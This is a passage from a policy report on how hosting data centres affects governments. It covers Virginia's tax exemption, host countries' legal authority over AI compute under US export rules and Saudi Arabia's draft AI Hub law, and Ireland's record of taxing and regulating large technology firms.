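When Virginia lawmakers created the state's data center tax exemption, they expected it to cost about $2.1 million a year, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia data center tax exemption*. The cost has since grown roughly 900-fold. From fiscal 2015 to 2024, the exemption made up 53 percent of Virginia's spending on economic incentives (JoJack, 2025, *JLARC*).

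The exemption costs close to what data centres pay in property tax, although opponents say it costs much more, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). Loudoun and Prince William counties together expect about $1.85 billion in property tax from data centres in fiscal 2027, compared with the $1.94 billion that the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. But the counties collect most of the property tax, while the state bears most of the cost of the exemption.

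Virginia's Department of Taxation estimates that the projects behind the fiscal 2025 exemption will generate $3.07 billion in taxes over five years, with $2.08 billion going to local governments and $994 million to the state. On these estimates, state and local governments together get back $1.58 for each dollar of tax given up, but the state treasury gets back about 51 cents. The legislature's audit commission, JLARC, estimated 48 cents, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

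Whether the exemption pays for itself depends on how much investment would have come anyway. The department follows an earlier JLARC estimate that 90 percent would have gone elsewhere. Its figures for fiscal 2024 and 2025 imply a break-even point, although it doesn't calculate one. With the exemption, state and local governments gain $2.11 billion after its cost. Without it, they would collect $8.58 billion in sales and other taxes if all the investment still came, and proportionally less if only some did. The exemption therefore loses money if more than about 25 percent of the investment (2.11 ÷ 8.58) would have come anyway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that speed matters more than tax breaks, which makes a higher share plausible, especially while power is scarce in other states.

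In 2026, Virginia's Senate voted to propose ending the exemption, while the House of Delegates wanted to extend it with new restrictions. The two chambers kept it and added a temporary tax on electricity use that could raise up to $1.2 billion from data centres. Laura TeKrony, a supervisor in Loudoun, has said the state should phase the exemption out, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. Her county gets 40 percent of its general fund from data centres, yet she supported a policy that could drive some of them away.

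### Few jobs and many competing offers

Operators reported investing $48.6 billion in Virginia in fiscal 2025 and adding 1,610 permanent jobs, or about $30 million for each new job. The data centres that reported to the state employed 9,395 people in total. The exemption cost about $207,000 per job that year, although the state estimates that the industry supports another 22,000 jobs elsewhere in the economy. Most of the economic benefit comes from construction, according to JLARC.

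A host would lose few permanent jobs if an operator left, so the threat of leaving should frighten voters less. Construction workers and their employers have more to lose if new projects stop.

National governments have also offered generous terms. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators that serve customers worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an eligible 100-megawatt site could save more than half a billion dollars. That exceeds the $350 million advantage of building in the UAE. The holiday had not taken effect by June 2026, and India hadn't fully settled who would qualify. If it works as operators hope, India could overtake the United States in the ranking, but the Indian government would give up much of the revenue that might have made it dependent.

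Nordic countries have offered low-tax electricity, and the United Kingdom plans discounted power and faster approvals in its "AI Growth Zones". Such competition keeps rents low because countries with similar sites must each give up part of their advantage to win a project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that an agreement among democracies on taxing AI could prevent a race to the bottom.

Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, has proposed ending his state's sales tax exemption for data centres, and at least 14 states besides Virginia have considered limiting or stopping their construction, according to The Commonwealth Institute. If many states ended their incentives at once, each would be less likely to lose data centres to the others. The UAE could then also charge more, since typical American incentives are worth almost as much as its lead over the United States.

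A government can become politically dependent on data centres even if they bring in little tax revenue. If it has given up a great deal to attract them, it may hesitate to admit that the deal was a mistake, and its officials may regulate operators leniently to secure the promised investment. Budget data alone would not show this dependence.

### Why the revenue can fall suddenly

If a host taxed profits, its revenue would change even faster than Loudoun's. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when its chips are new, but that amount could fall to tens of millions before the operator replaces them. A 5 percent increase in steady revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5 percent, since most costs stay the same. Demand for AI therefore affects taxable profits much more than location does.

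Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. That didn't immediately reduce property tax revenue, because counties tax servers and buildings, not share prices. The fall could still reduce revenue later if investors become less willing to finance new chips. Companies that rely on debt would be affected sooner. The largest cloud companies mostly pay for data centres out of profits, whereas Oracle has relied mainly on debt, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A county whose only tenant borrows heavily would therefore be at more risk than one with several rich operators.

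War is another risk for Gulf hosts. By one estimate they cite, insurance against war damage became nineteen times more expensive after the fighting began, reaching $5 million for $100 million of cover, or 5 percent of the insured amount. Their scenarios assume premiums of only 0.5 or 1 percent of a site's capital cost, so the table above may understate the damage to the UAE's position unless operators insure only a small part of their equipment. The war also disrupted the UAE's ports, so compute may be a poor hedge against losing oil exports in a conflict.

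### Which governments could become dependent

Loudoun is fiscally dependent on data centers. Its 40 percent share is about the same as Luciani's threshold for a rentier state, although he was writing about national governments and foreign income. Prince William is not far behind. Smaller counties that attract one huge site could become more dependent than either, because they have fewer other taxpayers.

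Virginia's state government, which could pass a law on AI models, has much less direct revenue to protect than the counties do. It might even gain if fewer operators claimed the exemption. The counties can still press state legislators to protect the industry, and legislators from northern Virginia have local budgets to consider. But the Senate's 2026 vote shows that this pressure doesn't always succeed.

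Very small countries could become dependent too. A 5-gigawatt campus would bring in at most $2.1 billion a year, which for a country of one million people is $2,100 per person, enough to change how the government funds itself. But few countries that small could host one, because it would use more electricity than London. A 500-megawatt site is more realistic and would bring in at most about $210 per person a year.

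Large countries are unlikely to depend on hosting revenue, but they could depend on technology companies in other ways, such as through corporation tax, as Ireland does. In the United States, the biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion on compute in 2026, roughly 2 percent of GDP. A president who feared a recession would have a reason to spare them from strict regulation, even if their data centres brought in very little federal revenue.

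## What laws and contracts let a host do with compute on its soil

A data centre may give its host authority even if it earns the host little money, because the host's inspectors, courts and police can reach the equipment. How much authority the host gains depends on its laws and on what it has promised investors and foreign governments. Other countries may also claim authority over the equipment.

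### Why compute is easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for regulating AI through its hardware. Nineteen researchers wrote the paper, several of them at OpenAI. The argument starts from the fact that datasets, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

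Compute is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large building that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, since whoever controls the chips can keep others from using them. It is also quantifiable, since officials can count the chips and work out how many calculations they can perform. The paper adds that a handful of companies dominate chip production, but this mostly helps the governments of the countries where those companies are based.

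A government could make cloud companies report any customer that uses enough compute to train a frontier model, or keep a register of AI chips. It could limit how chips connect to each other, so that nobody could combine them into a very large cluster. It could also require several parties to approve a risky training run before the chips would carry it out. In 2024 some of these ideas were in pilot schemes and others still needed basic research. Researchers disagreed about which were desirable.

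The paper also uses "policymaker" for anyone with the authority to change rules, including companies and coalitions of governments, so it doesn't show that a host in particular would hold these powers. A host learns little beyond the size of the cluster unless a law makes the operator report who its customers are.

Even a good law on compute would miss some dangers, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and a small, specialised model can be dangerous without much compute. Strict rules also give companies a reason to evade them or move. Reports on chip use could expose trade secrets and private data, so Sastry and colleagues would apply such rules only to industrial-scale compute.

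### A bloc of hosts and the comparison with OPEC

Phillips-Robins and colleagues go further, arguing that a government with compute on its soil can tax the operator, require it to work with local partners and make it keep certain data in the country. A company that has sunk capital in the country is also easier to inspect and negotiate with than one that serves its citizens from another continent. They expect hosts to have a substantial say over which safety tests a model must pass, although the developers' home countries would have the first claim.

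They compare a group of hosts to OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. They argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would probably be enough to do real economic damage if its hosts could credibly take it offline.

The threat of a shutdown would be strongest in the first few weeks. Suppose a bloc with 8 percent of the world's AI compute switched it all off. If capacity elsewhere doubled every ten months, the rate at which the record for a single site has grown, the rest of the world would make up the loss in about five weeks. Customers whose data was in the closed buildings would suffer for longer, and everyone would have less compute than if the bloc had kept running. An oil embargo is harder to outlast because new oilfields take years to develop.

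OPEC's members could also cut output because their governments had taken control of production. To cut the supply of compute, most hosts would have to order a foreign company to give up revenue, which would damage customers' trust. Seizing the data centre would bring little lasting benefit either. AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, so a host that cut itself off from the developer would soon be running an outdated model.

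The comparison works better for a bloc that sets common rules than for one that threatens to switch off the power. If ten hosts required the same safety test, developers would have few ways to avoid it, and no host would need to shut down a data center.

### Power over the site and power over the model

Hosts have considerable power over data centre buildings, and they use it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2026) catalogues 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that 12 percent had major setbacks, such as delays or cancellations. The usual causes were political or regulatory problems in the host country and shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips. Environmental rules were a persistent obstacle in the Netherlands. Officials can also use their authority to help projects, as in the UAE, where they can tell state-owned utilities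 to serve AI projects first.

Control over a model is a different matter, because it often requires the cooperation of a company that owns nothing on the site.

| What the host orders | Who has to obey | Effect on a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop building | The developer of the site | Limits future capacity but leaves existing chips running |
| Cut the electricity | The utility or the operator | Stops all work at the site, though training can resume elsewhere |
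| Report large customers and their chip use | The operator | Reveals that a large training run is under way, but not what the model can do |
| Stop serving one customer | The operator | Stops one AI company at this site only |
| Hand over safety test results | The AI company | Shows what the model can do, if the tests are good |

Cutting a data centre's electricity is a poor way to regulate a model, although it looks like the strongest of these orders. AI companies regularly save copies of a model during training, so they could resume training in another country and lose only the work done since the last copy. Every other customer of the data centre would also lose service. A host would probably cut the power only in an emergency, and it would first need to know about the emergency.

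The last order in the table is the most useful for AI safety and the hardest to give, because an AI company that rents chips may have no office, staff or property in the host country. The host can instead put the duty on the operator. For example, it could forbid operators to rent more than a certain amount of compute to any company that hasn't filed its test results with the regulator. The operator has a reason to comply because it has equipment to lose. The AI company then has to file the results or train its model elsewhere.

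Such a law would add to the host's legal power and information. It would do nothing for the host's supply of skilled staff.

### Which governments can give the orders

Under international law, a state can claim jurisdiction, the authority to make and enforce rules, on several grounds. Under the *territorial* principle, a state has authority over conduct on its territory and conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Under the *nationality* principle, it has authority over its citizens and companies wherever they act.

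Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Kenya, and a French company trains a model there that later harms people in Brazil. Kenya can claim authority because the training took place there. The United States can claim authority over the operator, France over the AI company, and Brazil over the harm. These claims can conflict. If Kenya ordered the operator to hand over its records and an American law forbade it, the operator would have to break one country's law.

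A country can regulate AI models without hosting them. The European Union has rules for models that companies sell in its market, though it hosts little of the world's AI compute. But hosting gives a country a better chance of enforcing its rules.

The United States and China already apply the nationality principle to data, through laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Richardson and colleagues asked how much of the world's compute a government might reach in the same way, through the companies that operate it. They built on earlier proposals that operators could keep records of how AI companies use compute, check the companies' promises and cut off those that break the rules.

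Their team searched for projects in 193 countries in 2024 and found them in 123, worth $360 billion in total. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. They counted well-known cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei as operators by default, then checked each case to exclude companies that had supplied only money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
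|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | About 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies are known to run fewer than one in five of the projects, but those projects account for 48 percent of total investment because they tend to be much larger. The share could be as high as 84 percent if American companies also run all the projects whose operator is unknown. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of investment is about 75 percent.

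Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over. They took an industry estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States and added 48 percent of the rest:

American reach = 54% + (46% × 48%) = about 76%

The 54 percent covers all of the large cloud companies' data centres, not only those used for AI. Epoch AI's newer estimates for AI compute place 72 percent in the United States and 10 percent in China. If American companies run 56 percent of the remaining 18 percent, the same share as for AI projects in the table, American reach extends to about 82 percent of AI compute.

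The data have other weaknesses. Companies and governments don't publish the number of chips at most sites, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for compute. Many Chinese projects are probably missing. The researchers also began their search by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", which may have favoured projects with government backing over commercial ones. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the United States and the UAE announced the Abu Dhabi campus.

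In 26 countries, American companies operated every project whose operator and value were known. In eight others, Chinese companies did. A host can order an American operator to keep records, but the US government can give the same company a conflicting order, and the company has far more to lose at home. This US authority weakens the host's independence, though it could help a host that lacks technical staff if American regulators were willing to share what they learned.

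A host could choose a domestic operator instead. But it would still need chips, and every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs.

### American conditions on chips in the Gulf

The US government has used that dependence to set terms for the Gulf's data centres. When the two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that American companies would operate the data centres and that the agreement contained strong guarantees against the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 his department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided that both met strict security and reporting requirements.

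These terms produce information a safety regulator needs, such as where the chips are and who is using them. But the companies must report it to American officials. An Emirati or Saudi regulator would benefit only if its country's law gave it access to the same records. The terms also reduce both governments' independence, since the United States can refuse the next shipment of chips. The published purpose of the terms is to keep chips away from China and other rivals, and they don't require anyone to test whether a model is dangerous.

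The US government also has authority over American operators in Abu Dhabi under the nationality principle. The UAE keeps its territorial authority, at least formally. If it ordered the campus to stop a training run, the American companies there would presumably ask their own government for help.

### The American rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies

US export law applies beyond US territory and US nationals. The newest example is the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, put into effect on 19 November 2026.

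Chinese companies already needed an American licence to buy advanced AI chips, and guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that this applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China too. But they could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts for shops and social media.

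The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The Stargate site in Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 newer chips in December 2025. An operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several small data centres if the centres work together as one.

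The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, the company making the change needs a licence. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they don't, they risk losing access to future chips.

When a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Malaysia for a Chinese customer, the United States claims authority because the chips rely on American technology, even though neither the location nor the parties are American. The claim still applies after a foreign manufacturer has built the chips into its own product. A foreign government can therefore help decide who uses a data centre in the host country, even one that is entirely locally owned and run.

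An extra requirement applies to five hosts: Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send them any advanced AI chips, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion too high. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. An American operator can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. Over time, this is likely to put more of these countries' compute under American operators, giving the United States jurisdiction over both the chips and the companies that run them.

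The Bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from them, limit their chip supply further or ban exports to particular companies. A host that ignored violations would risk its whole data centre industry, so the rule should make it more willing to enforce, though the enforcement would serve an American purpose.

The rule could most easily improve a host's information, which is one of the five parts of regulatory capacity. Operators now have to investigate who owns their customers, and a host could require copies of the results. That would be an easy way to start for a safety regulator, which also needs to know who is renting large amounts of compute, though a list of customers wouldn't show what they are training.

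The details may change, because the Bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of past arrangements could be challenged.

### Foreign law inside Saudi data centres

Saudi Arabia has proposed giving up some of its territorial authority by extending the idea of a data embassy, a data centre in one country under the legal control of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first data embassy in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

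The Saudi telecommunications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. It would create three kinds of "hub", each of which could be a whole data centre or a marked-off part of one:

- **Private Hub:** A foreign government runs the hub for its own use, under its own law. Saudi officials could enter only in an emergency such as a fire, according to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*.
- **Extended Hub:** A company runs the hub under an agreement with a foreign government, whose law applies.
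- **Virtual Hub:** A company registered in Saudi Arabia runs the hub, but each customer's content falls under the law of the customer's home country. Courts there could issue binding orders, and Saudi authorities would help to enforce them.

The Communications, Space, and Technology Commission's *CST Publishes a Public Consultation for the Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes the Extended and Virtual models as intended for major AI and cloud companies with customers around the world. If an American company trained a model in an Extended Hub under an agreement with the United States, American law would govern the hub. A Saudi safety inspector might have no right to enter it, because the provisions on Private Hubs would also apply to Extended Hubs unless the parties agreed otherwise, as Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) explains. However, *Shaping the future of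 data sovereignty* (2025), by the law firm CMS, finds the draft unclear on how far the immunities extend.

Saudi Arabia would keep some control. A Saudi authority would approve operators and keep a register of all hubs, and the government could step in if a Virtual Hub threatened national interests. The government could also end an agreement to protect national security or after a break in diplomatic relations. But the Virtual Hub would then have a transition period, for example 120 days, which is long enough to finish many training runs.

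The draft would mostly reduce the host's legal power and its access to information, which could be good or bad for safety. If the foreign country had strict rules for AI models, those rules would apply on Saudi soil, where there are currently none. If its rules were weak, Saudi Arabia would find it hard to add stronger ones later.

The draft has not become law and, despite its name, doesn't regulate AI models, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Saudi Arabia may have proposed it partly to obtain chips. Analysts told Computer Weekly in 2025 that the law would help the kingdom get American chips that it couldn't otherwise buy. Nvidia then agreed to supply 18,000 of them even though the law hadn't passed, so the promise of legal immunity may not have been necessary.

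### Promises not to change the rules

To guard against the obsolescing bargain, companies ask for stabilisation clauses, which protect them from later changes in tax or regulation. A *freezing* clause keeps the company under the law as it stood at signing. An *economic equilibrium* clause lets the government change the law but requires it to compensate the company for the cost.

India's planned tax holiday for foreign operators would last twenty years. Since 2024, Argentina's regime for large investments (RIGI) has offered qualifying projects thirty years of stable tax, customs and currency rules. If operators replace their chips every four years, twenty years covers five generations of chips and thirty years covers more than seven. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider it especially unwise to lock in tax breaks for decades when AI may change the economy so quickly.

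A tax promise mainly limits the money available for skilled staff, and the government can still regulate AI models. A clause that froze all regulation would be far more damaging. Hardly any government has a complete set of AI safety rules, so the host would be promising not to write the missing ones.

An economic equilibrium clause would require the host to compensate an operator for the cost of each new rule. Suppose a safety rule costs an operator $20 million a year and the clause has 25 years left to run. The host would owe the operator $500 million. A host that valued the rule at $50 million a year, as in the earlier example, should still adopt it. But its taxpayers would be paying for safety that mostly benefits people in other countries, which is hard to defend at an election.

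A clause that limits new regulation normally protects only the company that signed it. Such a promise to the owner of a data center wouldn't stop the host from imposing new duties on an AI company that rents chips inside, but the owner might still demand compensation if its tenant left because of those duties.

The safest time to settle these questions is before construction. A host can exclude safety rules from any stabilisation clause, require the operator to keep records of large training runs, and secure the right to inspect them. In return, it can offer to help the site open sooner. In the Carnegie model, opening a 100-megawatt site six months sooner is worth about $353 million to the operator. Record-keeping and inspections that cost $20 million a year for twelve years would have a present value of about $168 million at the model's 6 percent discount rate, leaving the operator about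 $185 million ahead.

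## Ireland's record of taxing and supervising the same technology firms

A government may hesitate to use even strong legal powers over a company that helps fund its budget. Ireland is the longest-running test of this. Since May 2018, it has supervised many of the world's largest technology companies under EU data protection law, on behalf of the whole EU. A few of these companies also provide a large part of Ireland's tax revenue.

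The Irish case tests fiscal dependence rather than hosting, because most of the tax revenue comes from profits that American companies record in their Irish subsidiaries, not from the data centres they run there. If a Dublin subsidiary owns the rights to a program, Ireland can tax the profit on sales in Germany even if the program runs on servers in Sweden. Ireland's budget watchdog found that future receipts will depend largely on what the biggest taxpayers earn in international markets, according to Echo Live's *Just three firms account for third of corporation tax receipts*.

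### What a few companies pay

Ireland collected €32.9 billion in corporation tax in 2025, almost a third of its total tax revenue, according to Revenue's *Corporation Tax* (2026), the tax authority's annual analysis. This excludes a one-off payment from Apple. Ten companies paid 56 percent of the total, or 59 percent if related companies count as one group.

Tax returns are confidential, so the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's independent budget watchdog, has to estimate what the largest payers contribute. Cronin (2026), in *More concentration, more risk*, estimated that the top three groups paid 46 percent of corporation tax in 2024 and that the two technology groups among them paid almost €11 billion. He concedes the method is crude. The three are Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly, according to the Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026). Turner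 (2026), in *Fiscal warning*, a news report on the council's December assessment, put the top three's share in 2025 at about 43 percent.

Two technology companies paid about 11 percent of all Irish tax in 2024. This is far below Luciani's 40 percent threshold for a rentier state, but Luciani was writing about revenue from a whole industry, while this revenue depends on the decisions of two boards of directors.

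Ireland's finance department also estimates how much of the tax is "excess", meaning that activity in the Irish economy can't explain it. The figure for 2025 was €18.4 billion, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026). This money is nearly a pure windfall, and it made up 56 percent of corporation tax and about 13 percent of all government revenue.

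The government saves part of this money in the Future Ireland Fund and similar reserves but has come to rely on the rest. Turner reports that without the excess tax, the 2026 budget would show a deficit of almost €11 billion, rising to about €20 billion by 2030. The finance department has modelled a worse case, in which corporation tax falls back to its 2020 level of €11.8 billion and the 2030 deficit is nearly €30 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ireland Warns of Large Deficit if Corporate Tax Receipts Shrink* (2025).

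Government employment in Ireland has risen 50 percent since 2014, compared with a typical rise of 9 percent across OECD countries. Robinson, Torvik and Verdier's model, in which politicians spend windfalls on public jobs, would predict this. But 2014 came at the end of years of austerity, and Ireland's population has grown quickly since.

Cronin lists "tighter regulation of the industry" among the events that could sharply reduce the technology companies' profits and therefore Irish revenue. He means regulation anywhere, but one of the few agencies that can impose it across a continent is based in Dublin.

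### How one small country came to supervise for 27

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gives each company that operates across borders a lead authority, the regulator of the country where the company has its main European base. Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all have their main European base in Ireland, so their lead authority is usually Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

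The DPC investigates and writes a draft decision, then sends it to the other national authorities whose residents the case affects. Those authorities have four weeks to object. If the DPC doesn't accept an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. The Board normally decides by a two-thirds majority, and the DPC has to rewrite its decision to match.

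### Signs of a cautious regulator

The early cases were slow. In June 2013 the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could reach it. The Irish data protection commissioner at the time declined to investigate. Schrems went to court, and the case reached the EU's highest court twice. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Meta, Facebook's owner, in May 2023, almost ten years after the complaint.

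Schrems's organisation, noyb, filed four similar complaints on the day the GDPR took effect, which happened to test how quickly different national regulators would act. The French authority kept the complaint about Google, because Google's Irish office didn't yet make the relevant decisions, and fined the company €50 million eight months later. The complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went to Ireland, which didn't finish them until January 2023. In May 2021, while these were still open, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to start legal proceedings against Ireland for failing to enforce the law, but the Commission didn't.

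Some cases still take years. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into the dating app Tinder in January 2020 and fined its owner €11 million in November 2026.

The DPC's drafts are harder to excuse than its delays, which might only mean that the office was overworked. The drafts show what the DPC would have done if nobody had been able to overrule it.

| Case and year of final decision | Fine in the Irish draft | Fine after the Board's ruling |
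|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for targeted advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, legal basis for targeted advertising (2023) | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

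Even at the top of each range, the fines proposed in the five drafts total about €109 million, compared with €1.8 billion in final fines. The DPC had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by the end of 2025, according to *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. About 42 percent of that total was imposed only because other countries' regulators insisted on higher fines.

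The Board also widened the DPC's findings. The DPC's draft decision on Facebook accepted Meta's argument that it didn't need users' consent for targeted advertising because the advertising was part of its contract with them, but the Board rejected this. In cases about children, the Board made the DPC add findings against Instagram in 2022 and TikTok in 2023. When the Board told the DPC to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data, the DPC sued the Board and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025.

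Appointments have also caused disputes. In 2025 the government chose Niamh Sweeney, who had earlier worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, as one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners. Campaigners objected, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission. Her background gives her knowledge of the companies that a regulator needs, but this kind of movement between industry and agency is also a risk in the theory of regulatory capture. She took office in October 2025, so her appointment can't explain the earlier drafts.

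### The billions Ireland didn't want

The Apple case concerns the Irish government rather than the DPC, and it is the clearest evidence of the effects fiscal dependence can have. In August 2016 the European Commission found that two Irish tax rulings had given Apple an illegal subsidy. One Apple subsidiary's tax rate on its European profits had fallen to 0.005 percent by 2014. The Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion plus interest, nearly two years of the country's corporation tax revenue at the time.

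Ireland and Apple both appealed the European Commission's order that Ireland collect the tax from Apple. Ireland was also late in doing so, and the money went into a holding account in 2018 only after the Commission had started court action. Ireland and Apple won in 2020, but the EU's highest court upheld the order in a final ruling in September 2024. Apple paid €10.9 billion in 2024 and €1.7 billion in 2025, according to Ireland's public broadcaster, RTÉ (2026).

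Ireland took the unusual step of appealing against a European Commission decision that would have brought it €13 billion from Apple. The government argued that its tax authority had applied Irish law correctly and that the Commission was interfering in national tax policy. It may have believed both arguments, but the appeal also makes sense if ministers thought that future taxes from Apple and other companies watching the case were worth more than the €13 billion.

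The technology companies didn't leave Ireland after it collected back taxes from Apple. Excluding those back taxes, corporation tax revenue grew by 17 percent in 2025, and Ireland collected a record €10.8 billion in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026). Ireland may have escaped blame because it collected the back taxes under an EU order, and investors might have reacted differently if it had sent Apple the same bill on its own initiative.

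### Signs of a firm regulator

Ireland has imposed more in GDPR fines than any other EU country. In 2025 it imposed €530.8 million, which was 46 percent of the €1.15 billion that MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* reports for all the national authorities. But the maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, and Ireland supervises most of the largest companies, so even a lenient Irish regulator could end up with the highest total.

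Companies have also paid only a small part of the fines so far. An Irish court has to confirm a fine before it is payable, and the companies have appealed most of the large ones.

The decisions since 2024 are better evidence, because the DPC reached them without pressure from the Board. It fined LinkedIn €310 million and Meta €251 million in late 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million for sending Europeans' data to China and ordered the company to suspend the transfers, according to Irish Legal News' *Data protection complaints surge by 45 per cent*. No other authority objected to any of the three draft decisions. The LinkedIn fine is the most direct evidence that paying a lot of tax doesn't protect a company from penalties, because LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, one of the two technology companies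 that Irish revenue depends on most.

The DPC's tougher draft decisions might show that it had changed its mind, or only that it had learned to avoid losing another vote. By 2024 the Board had overruled it many times, and it knew roughly how large a fine the other authorities would accept.

Ireland expanded the DPC during the years when corporation tax revenue grew fastest, though a government determined to protect its largest taxpayers could have quietly underfunded it. In 2014 the office had about 30 staff and a budget of less than €2 million. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*, and its budget was about €28 million in 2024.

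Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has also intervened in the training of AI models. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' posts at the DPC's request, and it resumed the plan in 2025 after making changes the DPC had asked for. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from training its Grok model on users' posts, and X agreed to suspend the training. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's training in April 2025, which its *Annual Report 2025* lists among the year's main events. These cases are about privacy, and the DPC didn't test whether any model was dangerous. Still, a small country that relies on technology companies' taxes twice got a large AI developer to stop using data it wanted.

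### Caseload, procedure or money

The DPC received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45 percent more than the year before, and concluded 11,734. The Law Society of Ireland's *‘Unprecedented’ caseload for data watchdog* (2026) reports that Des Hogan, who chairs the DPC, called the increase unprecedented, and that many complainants had used AI to write longer and more complex submissions. The DPC also had 87 formal inquiries open, 53 of them cross-border, according to William Fry's *A Record Breaking Year*. A caseload this large would slow down any regulator. But the Irish government sets the DPC's budget, so a shortage of staff in the early years was partly the government's choice.

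Irish procedure also adds delay by letting companies go to court before the DPC has finished. In October 2025 the DPC sent Meta a draft decision with a possible fine of up to €430 million. Meta challenged the draft, and the High Court rejected every part of the challenge seven months later, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026). The French authority acted quickly in the Google case partly because it didn't have to share its draft with anyone.

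Neither explanation accounts for the low fines in the drafts. An overworked official can propose €200 million as quickly as €36 million.

Legal caution might explain the modest fines and narrow findings of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). It had to defend each decision in Irish courts against some of the best-funded companies in the world, and a modest fine on a narrow finding is less likely to fail on appeal. Its reading of the law wasn't unusual, either. When it circulated its draft decisions on Facebook and Instagram, only 10 of the 47 other authorities objected to its view of Meta's contract. The EU's highest court took a stricter view in another case in July 2023, which suggests that the DPC was mistaken, though it isn't evidence of an improper motive.

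The record doesn't fit well with the idea that the DPC was protecting revenue, which would have made it most lenient towards the companies that pay the most tax. Four of the five fines in the table fell on Meta's services, and Meta isn't among the top three taxpayers. Apple is absent from the table, but its business depends much less on personal data. Still, Ireland has reasons to please companies outside the top three. Multinationals in just three sectors pay almost 30% of the state's tax and social insurance receipts, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s reliance on multinationals extends ‘far beyond’ corporation tax, warns watchdog* (2026). A reputation for easy regulation would help to attract all of them.

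Legal caution and a staff shortage probably explain most of what the DPC did before 2023, and the government's wish to keep investors happy probably made both worse. The influence of money is much easier to see in the Apple case, where ministers made the decision themselves.

### How other countries' regulators limited the damage

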